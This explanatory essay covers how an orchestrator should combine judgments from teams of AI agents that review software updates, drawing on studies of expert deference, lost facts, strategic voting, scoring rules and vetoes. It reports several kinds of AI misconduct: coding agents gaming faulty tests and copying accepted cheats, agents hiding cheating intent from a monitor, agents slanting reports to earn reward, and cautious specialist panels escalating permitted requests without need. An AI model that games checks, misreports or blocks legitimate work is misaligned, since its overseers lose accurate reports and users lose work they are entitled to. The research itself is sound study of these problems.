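Language models don't do this reliably either. In 2025, Li, Naito and Shirado published a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks and found that groups of leading models failed, much as people do, to integrate scattered information.

### Teams that hold their experts back

A team may also fail to use knowledge that one member has stated openly. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of four models. Each model gave an opinion privately and then shared it. The models talked for four rounds in random order, and the team's answer was the majority of their final answers.

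Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In two, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, a version of the student election, the team ranks four candidates. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the information behind the correct ranking and scored rankings by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position. In half of the comparison, they also told the team which agent was the expert.

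| Total error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team that doesn't know who the expert is | Team that knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 20–21 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

This design separates a failure to identify the expert from a failure to use the expert's knowledge. On the Moon task, naming the expert made no difference, so the whole gap of about ten points came from failing to use what the expert knew. This happened even though the instructions told the team to adopt the expert's complete ranking and change it only for a clear reason. In the student election, failing to identify the expert accounted for over two fifths of the gap.

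The conversation itself wasn't the problem. When all four agents had the expert's information, the team did about as well as a single expert.

The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too readily. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use on the sunlit side of the Moon, where spacesuits control the temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that made more such proposals had larger errors relative to the expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 in the election. Teams that deferred more did better. The pattern was weaker and not statistically significant on the yacht task. These correlations can't prove that compromise caused the errors. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they didn't test this.

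Teams fell further behind the expert as they grew from two to four to eight agents, even when they knew whom to follow. In separate tests without an expert, one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result, but the team's error rose only slightly. The same tendency to compromise may have protected the teams.

These three tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models from 2024, so newer models may defer better. Rankings are also unusually easy to compromise on. The shop's agents can't compromise on a yes-or-no answer, although they could on a probability.

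#### Reading the benchmark results

Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, SimpleQA contains questions with short factual answers, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult expert questions.

| Percentage correct | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one model right |
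|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

In the paper, teams that didn't know who their expert was fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of an ideal that picks a model with the right answer on every question, if there is one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ideal scored 47.5 and the team 28, so the gap was (47.5 − 28)/47.5, or 41.1 per cent. Teams that knew the expert fell short of the ideal by 3.7 to 24.2 per cent. The paper's headline misdescribes the first range as how far teams fall short of their experts even when they know who the expert is.

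Those better-informed teams also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, scoring 36 per cent against 29 on Humanity's Last Exam. But the "expert" named to them was the model that did best on that particular question, which no real orchestrator could know. The teams still did not make full use of this almost perfect hint, and naming an agent with a good general record may not help as much.

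The most realistic comparison pits teams that didn't know which member was the expert against the simpler alternatives. These teams beat voting without discussion on every benchmark, and doubled its score on Humanity's Last Exam. Choi and colleagues used equally good copies of a model, whereas these teams were very uneven, which may be why the findings seem to conflict. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 alone scored 29 per cent and the other three models scored between 12.5 and 15 per cent. An equal vote lost GPT-5's advantage, and discussion seems to have recovered most of it by moving the others towards better answers. The owner could have had the same accuracy for less money by asking GPT-5 alone. On MATH-500, where the two weakest members scored below 40 per cent, the team was still ten points behind its best model after discussion.

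### Facts that disappear during discussion

Even a team that reaches the right verdict may lose the information behind it. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues divided 710 ethical disputes and 1,044 news topics into short factual statements. GPT-5 marked the facts that could change someone's judgment, and human checkers agreed with about three quarters of its labels. The agents each received some of the facts and an initial "yes" or "no" position, then talked for three rounds.

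At the start, the agents' statements included nearly all the critical facts. By the third round, between 22 and 72 per cent of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's statement, depending on the model, the topic and who could talk to whom. Agents would lose some facts anyway as they restate their views more briefly, but agents based on GPT-4.1 dropped 68 per cent of the critical facts when they discussed the news, compared with 19 per cent when they wrote three rounds without reading one another. The measure counts only what the agents state, so a missing fact may still have influenced an answer, but an orchestrator that reads only the final statements won't see it.

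Specific details disappeared more often than general claims. In the shop, "order numbers run in sequence" might become "order links could be more secure", which no longer tells the reader that anyone can read every order. Wan and colleagues also had a group of agents discuss ethical cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The group reached the wrong verdict in 19 per cent of them. Some of those errors may have causes other than lost details, such as the positions the agents had to start from.

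Telling agents to be stubborn preserved disagreement but hardly affected the loss of facts. A team combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 per cent of the critical news facts, compared with 36 per cent for a team of three GPT versions. But the mixed team did only slightly better than the 56 per cent average for teams made up of only GPT-4.1 (32 per cent), only Gemini (65 per cent) or only Qwen (72 per cent).

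A false fact may keep more of its influence through discussion than a bad ranking does. When one agent received misinformation as its evidence, that misinformation appeared in 59 per cent of the groups' final outputs. Agents may also have their own reasons to misreport, which the next section considers.

### When discussion is worth having

The best reason for the shop's agents to talk is that they have examined different things. They should exchange findings even if they all accept q, because a hidden profile can produce unanimous agreement. Telling the agents who knows what also helps. In one version of Pappu and colleagues' student election, each agent was the expert on one candidate. Telling the team who had studied which candidate lowered its error from 5.0 to 3.8. A single agent with all the information had an error of 2.6.

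Arguing about the verdict is useful in fewer cases. If the agents already agree and have no new facts to share, there is no minority with the right answer to persuade the others, and a debate is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. If they disagree, discussion is most promising when one of them can offer a reason that the others can check, such as steps for opening another customer's order. It is least promising among copies of one model that have read the same code. If one agent has a much better record than the rest, the orchestrator can give its judgment more weight instead of holding a debate, which avoids the risk that the others will change its mind.

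The reading required for discussion also adds up quickly. If five agents all read one another's messages for four rounds, they read 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 messages in total. An orchestrator that passes a specific question to one agent at a time avoids most of this reading.

### Recording independent judgments first

Before any discussion, each specialist should privately give its findings, its judgment on each premise and its probabilities. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, does something similar with human experts. The experts answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers privately, sometimes over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a confident or senior member to dominate. An orchestrator can also make the exchange anonymous by removing the agents'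 names when it circulates their reasons, but then the agents lose the benefit of knowing who has which expertise. It could instead attach names to findings and leave them off verdicts.

The first answers are also the only ones the orchestrator can treat as separate evidence. In the sabotage study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, 417 of 447 private answers given after the discussion exactly repeated the group's agreed score. Suppose one of the shop's agents accepts q and two reject it, but all three accept it after talking. If the odds start even and each agent is right 80 per cent of the time, three independent "yes" answers would give odds of 64 to 1 in favour of q, while the original answers give 4 to 1 against it. Neither figure is right if the two agents changed their minds for a good reason, so the orchestrator should ask for that reason and check it.

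Private reports also preserve the details that discussion tends to remove. The orchestrator can copy each finding into a list, with the name of the agent that made it, and consult that list when it decides. Wan and colleagues propose a shared record of this kind but haven't tested one.

Finally, if the owner keeps the specialists' answers from both before and after discussion, she can check whether discussion helps in her own shop. Suppose that over 200 past updates it corrected nine wrong majorities and overturned five right ones. She would have four more correct decisions, but she would still be worse off if the nine corrections released sound updates a few days sooner and the five mistakes let security holes through.

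## Reports slanted by what a specialist is rewarded for

Most of the rules so far assume that specialists report their findings honestly. That assumption seems safe when all the agents serve one principal. The shop's agents own no shares in a rival and gain nothing when an update fails, so they appear to have no reason to mislead the owner.

An agent can send slanted reports even if it has no interests of its own, because training strengthens whatever answers earn a reward. Suppose the security agent's training gave it one point for every real hole it reported and took away a quarter of a point for every false alarm. Reporting a hole then gains points on average whenever the probability of a hole is above 0.2, where the expected gain (0.2 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 0.25). After such training, the agent would report a hole, and so reject q, even when the evidence gave the update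 a 75 per cent chance of being secure. An instruction to find flaws can have a similar effect, as with the aggressive reviewers in *MARS* that objected to correct answers.

Training can also reward agreement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) says language models tend to agree with their users because they are trained on what human evaluators prefer. Other trained behaviour looks more strategic. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised coding agents when a monitor saw signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. The effects may also extend beyond the rewarded task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes an Anthropic experiment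 in which models that learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated situations.

No agent in these cases worked out which false report would change a group's verdict, as a strategic person might. But training could produce the same behaviour without planning. If developers reward the testing agent whenever the system reaches the verdict that agent favours, they reinforce any false report that helps produce that verdict. The theory of strategic voting predicts which false reports would do this. The theory is less useful for an agent with a fixed habit of finding fault, because such an agent will slant its reports under any aggregation rule.

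### Misreporting a premise to change the verdict

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a rule from the incentive to do so. A member has an opportunity if it disagrees with the group's judgment on some proposition and could reverse that judgment by misreporting its own, perhaps on a different proposition. Whether it has an incentive depends on its preferences.

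Suppose the orchestrator uses the premise-based procedure on the shop's original update, and each agent cares only about getting the verdict it believes is right. If all three report honestly, p and q each pass by two votes to one and the update goes out, although the testing and security agents oppose it. The testing agent honestly rejects p and accepts q. If it falsely rejects q as well, q fails by two votes to one and the orchestrator holds the update back. The security agent can also block the update by falsely rejecting p. Under the conclusion-based procedure, neither agent gains from lying, because a false vote could only help the release.

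Whatever the others report, an agent never does worse by accepting both premises if it favours the release and rejecting both if it opposes it. If all the agents vote this way, each premise gets as many votes as the release would get in a direct vote. The two procedures then always give the same verdict, and Dietrich and List call them strategically equivalent for agents of this kind.

The premise-based procedure's advantage in large groups therefore disappears. With eleven agents of reliability 0.65, the procedure approves 72 per cent of sound updates if the agents report honestly but 30 per cent if they all vote for their preferred verdict. With three agents, average accuracy hardly changes, but the owner gets a false record of the reasons.

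The same risk existed in the French Constituent Assembly. List reports that the political theorist Jon Elster thought separate votes on the premises might have given France a second chamber, but only if no group had misrepresented its opinions. The reactionaries, for example, could have blocked the chamber by denying that it would bring stability.

Agents that only want the group's judgment on each premise to match their own have no incentive to lie under premise-based voting. A false vote on one premise can't bring the group closer to the agent's view of that premise, and it doesn't affect the others. Dietrich and List call such agents "reason-oriented". An orchestrator can encourage specialists to be reason-oriented by rewarding each one for accuracy on its own premise and never for the final verdict.

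Letting each specialist decide its own premise reduces but does not eliminate opportunities for manipulation. In the earlier example of expert rights, the testing agent found that the update worked but suspected that the login form was insecure. It had no vote on q, but it could still have blocked the release by falsely rejecting p. With that example's reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the release was right with probability 0.73, so the lie would usually have held back a sound update.

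Dietrich and List prove that if the agents also judge whether the release rule is correct, the only way to combine their reports that is immune to manipulation and always gives complete and consistent judgments is a dictatorship. The theorem requires the combining rule to work for any combination of consistent reports, and to be capable of both accepting and rejecting every proposition that logic doesn't settle. The shop's owner avoids this result by fixing the release rule herself. The earlier rule that accepts p, q or the release only when all the agents do is then immune to manipulation, but it approves very few sound updates.

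Even a dictatorship is immune to slanted reports only if the dictator wants the group to adopt its honest judgment. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants an expert panel to deny it, because a denial would keep taxes low. Similarly, a security agent that earns a point for every hole the orchestrator accepts would slant its reports under premise-based voting, conclusion-based voting or any other rule that gives its reports some influence, so the developer has to change the reward.

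### Three motives and the information each agent sees

Terzopoulou and Endriss ask when each agent does best by reporting honestly under their weighted vote, assuming that the others are honest too. The vote gives more weight to agents that judged only one premise.

Agents whose goal is for the group to be right report honestly whether or not they can see the other answers. The combining rule already makes the best use of honest reports, so a false report can't improve the result on average.

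Agents rewarded for matching the group's answer are honest only while they can't see how the others answered. Suppose an agent is right about q 65 per cent of the time and the group is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the agent's honest answer matches the group's with probability 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59, while the opposite answer matches with probability 0.41. Once the agent can see that everyone else has accepted q, it does best by accepting q too, whatever it found. The orchestrator should therefore collect answers privately before sharing any of them, as it should before a discussion. It should also not measure an agent's reliability by how often it agrees with the panel, since that would reward copying.

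Agents that want the group to adopt their own views report honestly if the orchestrator fixes which premises they judge, because reversing an answer can only move the group away from the agent's view. If they can choose which premises to report on, they can gain influence by leaving one out. Suppose two agents with a reliability of 0.6 have each judged both premises, p and q, and a specialist with a reliability of 0.8 has judged only p. The specialist outvotes the other two on p, so the first agent's answer on p has no effect. On q, the two agents have equal weight and a coin toss settles disagreements, so the first agent's view prevails 76 per cent of the time. If the first agent reports only on q, the rule wrongly gives it a specialist's weight, and its view on q always prevails.

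This trick could lower the group's accuracy. If three agents had judged both premises and reported honestly, their majority would be right about q 64.8 per cent of the time. If one of them pretended to be a specialist, it would outvote the other two and reduce that to 60 per cent. The orchestrator can prevent this by setting the weights from its own assignments and its logs of which files each agent opened, and ignoring how much each agent chose to report.

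The result is compatible with Dietrich and List's because these agents care only about agreement on the premises. An agent that cared about the verdict could still gain by misreporting a premise, even with fixed questions.

### Cheating that spreads after an accepted cheat

Vaid's study shows how strongly some language models respond to what others did and what the system accepted. It comprises 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents wrote code for programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could be honest by submitting correct code that failed the test or reporting the fault, or they could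 cheat by making the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer. Such cheating is a form of *reward hacking*, earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a system grades the work.

One sentence about how code gets accepted was enough to make many agents cheat. When agents working alone read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated, although those agents worked in teams whose shared record was still empty.

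The cheating then spread through the teams' shared records. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. To separate the effect of the label from that of the example, Vaid planted identical cheats with different labels. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated anyway.

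Vaid offers two compatible explanations: the label acts as permission, and the record supplies a method that works. The results for rejected cheats suggest that the method matters even without permission.

Warnings were less effective once a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the record already showed it as accepted. The habit also carried over to new problems within the same conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time.

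In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The effect did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Of the 17 experiments, 14 used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents in one real incident probably found a message board of exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have influenced them less than it seemed.

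The main lesson for an orchestrator is to be careful about which work it labels as accepted. Suppose the shop's agents share a log, and the orchestrator marks a testing report as accepted because the visible tests passed. If the developer's agent had written code to suit those tests, every agent that read the log would learn the method. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and sending warnings before that point. Deleting rejected cheats from the log might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

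### Strategic voting under unanimity

Agents that want only the right verdict may still misreport if the rule for combining their reports uses them poorly. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show this for juries that must be unanimous to convict.

Suppose the owner releases an update only if all three of her agents approve it. Each agent has a 0.8 probability of judging the whole update correctly, half of all updates are sound, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An agent that finds a fault might reason that its vote matters only if the other two approve. If they vote honestly and both approve, the update is sound with probability 0.8, even given the fault it found. The agent should therefore ignore its own finding and approve.

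If every agent always approved despite finding a fault, approval would carry no information. In the model's equilibrium, an agent that finds a fault is indifferent between approving and objecting. With three agents, such an agent approves 29 per cent of the time.

| | 3 honest agents | 3 strategic agents | 11 honest agents | 11 strategic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound updates approved | 0.8% | 8% | Almost 0% | 14% |
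| Sound updates refused | 49% | 37% | 91% | 37% |

The unanimity requirement, which should prevent wrongful approvals, thus allows more of them as the group grows.

People do vote somewhat like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, which used groups of three and six, many people under the unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory fitted individual votes better than group decisions. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) responds to the theory by adding the possibility of a mistrial or of communication before the vote. Honest voting can then be an equilibrium, and when it is, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

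Language models would need to know the decision rule and reason about the other agents to vote this way deliberately. The orchestrator can avoid this by asking the agents for findings and probabilities, not telling them the rule, and applying any threshold afterwards.

### Advisers with known biases

The owner may know which way an adviser is biased. In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan study a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. They find that consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

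Suppose the owner asks how many days to test an update, and the security agent favours more testing than she would. If it exaggerates the danger, an agent that favours quick releases gains by exposing the exaggeration. A second agent that also favours long tests has much less reason to object. Even opposed experts don't reveal everything they know in a single round, but they can if the decision maker allows rebuttals.

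The result depends on how much control the principal keeps. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that when the principal delegates the choice, a second expert can help even if it is at least as biased as the first, and that experts with equal biases are better than experts with opposite ones. The least biased adviser isn't always the best choice. Park and Squintani (2024) analyse a leader's choice between an adviser with similar aims but imprecise or overlapping information and a more biased adviser with better or independent information. A slightly slanted security scanner may be more useful to the shop's owner than another neutral agent that has read the same code.

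Opposite slants lose their special value if they are fixed habits. Suppose half of all updates are secure. A fault-finding agent accepts 40 per cent of secure updates and 5 per cent of insecure ones, while an easy-going agent accepts 95 per cent of secure updates and 60 per cent of insecure ones. An orchestrator that uses the fault-finder's reports as well as possible is right 67.5 per cent of the time. Adding the easy-going agent doesn't improve that, but adding a second fault-finder with independent mistakes raises it to 77 per cent. Krishna and Morgan's opposed experts are useful because each anticipates or answers the other, which two agents writing separate reports don't do.

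### Paying advocates to search

A principal might instead give specialists opposing biases on purpose. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this can produce more information when the principal can't observe how hard an agent searches and can reward it only based on the decision.

Suppose the shop's owner releases an update early if she sees only evidence in its favour, cancels it if she sees only evidence against it, and keeps to the normal schedule if she sees both or neither. If she rewards one neutral investigator only when the update is released early or cancelled, it has no reason to keep searching once it finds evidence for one side. Evidence for the other side would return the update to the normal schedule and lose the investigator its reward, so it might even conceal such evidence. If she instead uses two advocates, one rewarded for an early release and the other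 for a cancellation, each has a reason to search for its own side's evidence. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to rewards that depend on the information provided as well as the decision, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

Advocates also have an incentive to hide whatever hurts their side, so the system relies on the opposing advocate to find it. The orchestrator should ignore the verdict an advocate was assigned and weigh only its evidence.

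The case for advocates is weaker in the shop than in a court. An orchestrator can read an agent's log to see which files it opened and which tests it ran, and developers can reward the agent for real findings on either side. Assigning sides may still be an easy way to make sure an agent looks for the evidence against a popular answer.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* makes an honest probability the report with the best expected score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950. It charges an agent the squared difference between its reported probability x and the outcome, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If the agent's actual belief is c, its expected loss is

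c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x² = (x − c)² + c(1 − c)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when x = c. The logarithmic loss that Papamarkou and colleagues use to set agents' exponents is also proper.

Using the plain difference between report and outcome as the penalty instead would reward exaggeration. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. The security agent's training, described at the start of this section, had a related fault. It rewarded a yes-or-no alarm at a threshold of 0.2, which gave the agent no reason to report how likely a hole was.

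Proper scoring works only if the agent has no other stake in its report. Suppose the orchestrator releases an update when q has a probability of at least 0.8. The security agent believes 0.9, but also earns a small bonus whenever the orchestrator holds an update back. Reporting 0.79 adds only 0.11², or about 0.012, to its expected Brier loss, so a bonus of 0.02 on the same scale would more than offset the penalty for lying. Scoring also requires known outcomes, so the owner has to investigate at least a random sample of the held-back updates.

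### Correcting for a known slant

If the owner can't retrain an agent, the orchestrator can correct its reports by giving "yes" and "no" separate weights, as described earlier. The fault-finding agent above criticizes habitually, so its "yes" is stronger evidence than its "no". Starting from even odds, a "yes" from it raises the probability of q to 0.89, while a "no" lowers it only to 0.39.

The correction can't restore evidence the agent left out. A "no" from this agent might be based on a working attack or a vague suspicion, and both lower the probability to 0.39 unless the orchestrator asks for the evidence. The correction also goes out of date when a developer changes the model or the prompt. Training against the corrected result could make the slant worse, because an agent that gains from delays would get more reward by exaggerating enough to offset the correction.

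To measure a slant, the orchestrator can have an agent review the same past updates under a neutral prompt and under one that asks it to find flaws. Suppose that, out of 20 insecure and 20 secure updates, the agent catches 14 holes and raises three false alarms under the neutral prompt, but catches 19 holes and raises 12 false alarms under the flaw-finding prompt. The flaw-finding prompt is then useful for finding holes but poor for judging whether an update is secure. The owner can still use it to search, and have a testing tool check each reported hole before the orchestrator rejects q.

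## Error costs, vetoes and referring the decision to the principal

The orchestrator can use honest, well-calibrated reports to estimate how likely an update is to be sound. Whether to release it also depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm the owner. A 75 per cent chance of being sound may be enough for an update that changes the shop's colours but far too low for one that changes how the shop takes payments.

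### The approval threshold

Let P be the probability that releasing the update is right, A the cost of a wrongful approval and R the cost of a wrongful refusal. Releasing has an expected loss of (1 − P) × A, and holding back has an expected loss of P × R. Releasing is at least as good when

P ≥ A/(A + R)

If a wrongful approval is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8, and if it is 20 times as bad, 0.95. In the earlier example of expert rights, the agents unanimously opposed a release that was right with probability 0.73. The owner should overrule them only if a wrongful approval is less than about 2.8 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

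Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same rule for classifiers. He points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one mainly annoys a customer. With Elkan's illustrative figures, the bank should be 85 per cent sure that a $100 payment is legitimate before approving it, and 96 per cent sure for a $1,000 payment.

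Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose releasing a sound update would earn the shop's owner £1,000, releasing an unsound one would lose her £4,000, and holding either back would neither earn nor lose her anything. A wrongful refusal costs her the £1,000 she would have earned, so the threshold is 0.8. If she counted that £1,000 twice, as a gain from releasing a sound update and again as a loss from holding it back, the threshold would fall to 0.67.

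In a weighted vote, the error costs have the same effect as one more vote. The orchestrator should release the update if its log-odds are at least ln(A/R). If A/R is 4, this threshold is 1.39, the weight of a "no" from an agent with a reliability of 0.8. The economists Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also account for the consequences of both errors when they combine a committee's opinions.

A single cost for wrongful approval is too crude when some faults are much worse than others. Suppose delaying a sound update costs £1,000, broken discount codes cost £2,000 and a data leak costs £50,000. If an update has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the codes and no other risk, the expected loss is £200 from releasing it and £900 from holding it back. If the 10 per cent risk is of a leak instead, the expected loss from releasing the update rises to £5,000, while the loss from holding it back is still £900.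 Both updates have a 90 per cent chance of being sound, but the orchestrator should release only the first. It therefore needs a separate probability for each fault.

### Vetoes and votes as thresholds

Counting objections also sets a threshold, usually an unstated one. Suppose three reviewers each examine the whole update, and each catches a flaw with probability 0.7 and objects to a sound update with probability 0.1. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that 10 per cent of updates have a flaw. The last two columns give the average cost per update, counting a wrongful refusal as 1 and a missed flaw as 5 or 20.

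| Rule | Flawed updates released | Sound updates blocked | Cost if a missed flaw counts as 5 | Cost if it counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single veto (one objection blocks) | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Majority (two objections block) | 21.6% | 2.8% | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Unanimity (only three objections block) | 65.7% | 0.1% | 0.33 | 1.31 |

For the single veto, the last figure is 0.1 × 0.027 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.271 = 0.30. The veto has the lowest expected loss when a missed flaw is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and majority voting has the lowest when the ratio is five.

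An update is sound with probability 0.996 if no reviewer objects, 0.92 if one does, 0.36 if two do, and 0.03 if three do. Letting one reviewer veto an update therefore blocks updates that are 92 per cent likely to be sound, which makes sense only if a missed flaw is more than about 11.6 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Majority rule is better when a missed flaw is between about 0.5 and 11.6 times as bad. These figures assume honest reviewers, since strategic ones may vote differently under a veto.

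In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) study how many votes a committee should require to approve a project when its members want the same thing but judge projects differently. They find that it should require more than a simple majority if members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, and bad projects are common or costly enough. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely and a project picked at random would break even, a simple majority is best.

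They also consider hierarchies, where each level sees only what the level below has approved. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires unanimous approval, but it needs fewer evaluations. An orchestrator that gives every reviewer a veto could likewise call them one at a time and stop at the first objection. In the example, that takes 2.6 reviews per update on average instead of three. But the developer would then learn of only one fault at a time, which could easily outweigh the savings in reviews.

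### How vetoes accumulate

Giving each new specialist a veto as a precaution also adds false alarms. The table continues the example, with a missed flaw counting as 20.

| Reviewers | Sound updates blocked by a single veto | Cost with a single veto | Objections the best rule requires | Cost with the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.37 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.59 | 4 | 0.03 |

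Adding reviewers makes the owner worse off if a single veto is enough to reject, but much better off if the voting rule is adjusted for the larger committee. Sah and Stiglitz prove a more general result, using an approximation for large committees. They show that the number of approvals required should rise as the committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. Giving every member a veto raises the number required by one for each new member, which is too much.

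Counting objections works only if the reviewers look for the same flaws. Suppose each of three specialists can detect only flaws in its own subject, but any of them may raise a false alarm. A majority rule would then miss 86 per cent of flaws, because it blocks a flawed update only when a second agent objects by mistake. Letting any one agent veto an update would miss 24 per cent of flaws but also block 27 per cent of sound updates. In this case it is better to keep the vetoes and make them harder to use. If the orchestrator checked each objection before accepting it, and this cut each agent's false alarms from 10 to 2 per cent, the three vetoes would block only 6 per cent of sound updates.

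Real reviewers may also be too lenient for a majority vote to work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2 per cent. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9 per cent and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback. The best threshold lay between one objection and a majority, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find it. Even the four-objection rule missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, so changing the voting rule only partly made up for the judges' leniency.

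### A panel of cautious specialists

An orchestrator that reads its specialists' reports and then decides may treat one warning as a veto even if nobody told it to. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) found this pattern in several models. They turned public records, such as aviation accident reports, into 600 workplace scenarios. In each, an agent receives a request and must cooperate, refuse or escalate it to a higher authority. Each request comes in four versions, some with added pressure such as urgency.

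Eight models handled the requests in three ways. In the first, one agent decided alone. In the second, one specialist checked for policy violations, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and advised a final responder. In the third, three specialists each made one of those checks, reconsidered if they disagreed, and then advised the final responder.

| Average over eight models | One agent | One specialist, three checks | Three specialists |
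|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.1% | 59.9% | 55.5% |
| Needless escalation, when the agent should have cooperated or refused | 3.8% | 15.8% | 28.3% |
| Decisions to cooperate that were correct | 64% | 79% | 84% |

The last row favours the panel. When the panel cooperated, it was right more often, which an owner who fears wrongful approvals might value. But one specialist making all three checks provided most of that benefit with far fewer needless escalations.

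In one case, an analyst asked a librarian to find published reports on transport security. Two specialists recommended cooperating, but the third recommended escalating the request for higher review because the topic was security. The final responder escalated it, despite instructions not to do so merely because specialists disagreed. Mistral Small, one of the eight models, followed a lone recommendation to escalate 70 per cent of the time and a lone recommendation to cooperate 0.2 per cent of the time. Llama 3.2 3B had the opposite bias, following 81 per cent of lone recommendations to cooperate and none to escalate.

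A plain majority vote of the specialists' first recommendations escalated needlessly in about 15 per cent of cases on average, roughly half as often as the final responder. This comparison excludes cases without a majority, which numbered up to 491 of 2,400 for one model.

Sheshanarayana and Magar warn that they designed all three specialists to look for risks, so the results describe this design and not multi-agent deliberation in general. They also ran each combination only once, and most of the models were small. The shop's panel could have the same problem if every specialist had instructions to look for reasons against a release and none had to assess the harm from delaying it.

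### Referral as a third action

The orchestrator can also ask the owner to decide. This takes her time and delays the update, but may prevent a mistake. Suppose a wrongful refusal has a loss of 1, a wrongful approval a loss of 4 and a referral a loss of 0.2, and she always decides correctly. Referral is best when the probability that release is right is between 0.2 and 0.95, because approving and refusing then both have an expected loss above 0.2. Outside that range, the orchestrator should act alone. Referral is most useful at the approval threshold of 0.8, where approving and refusing each have an expected loss of 0.8. If the loss from a referral were greater than 0.8, the orchestrator should never ask.

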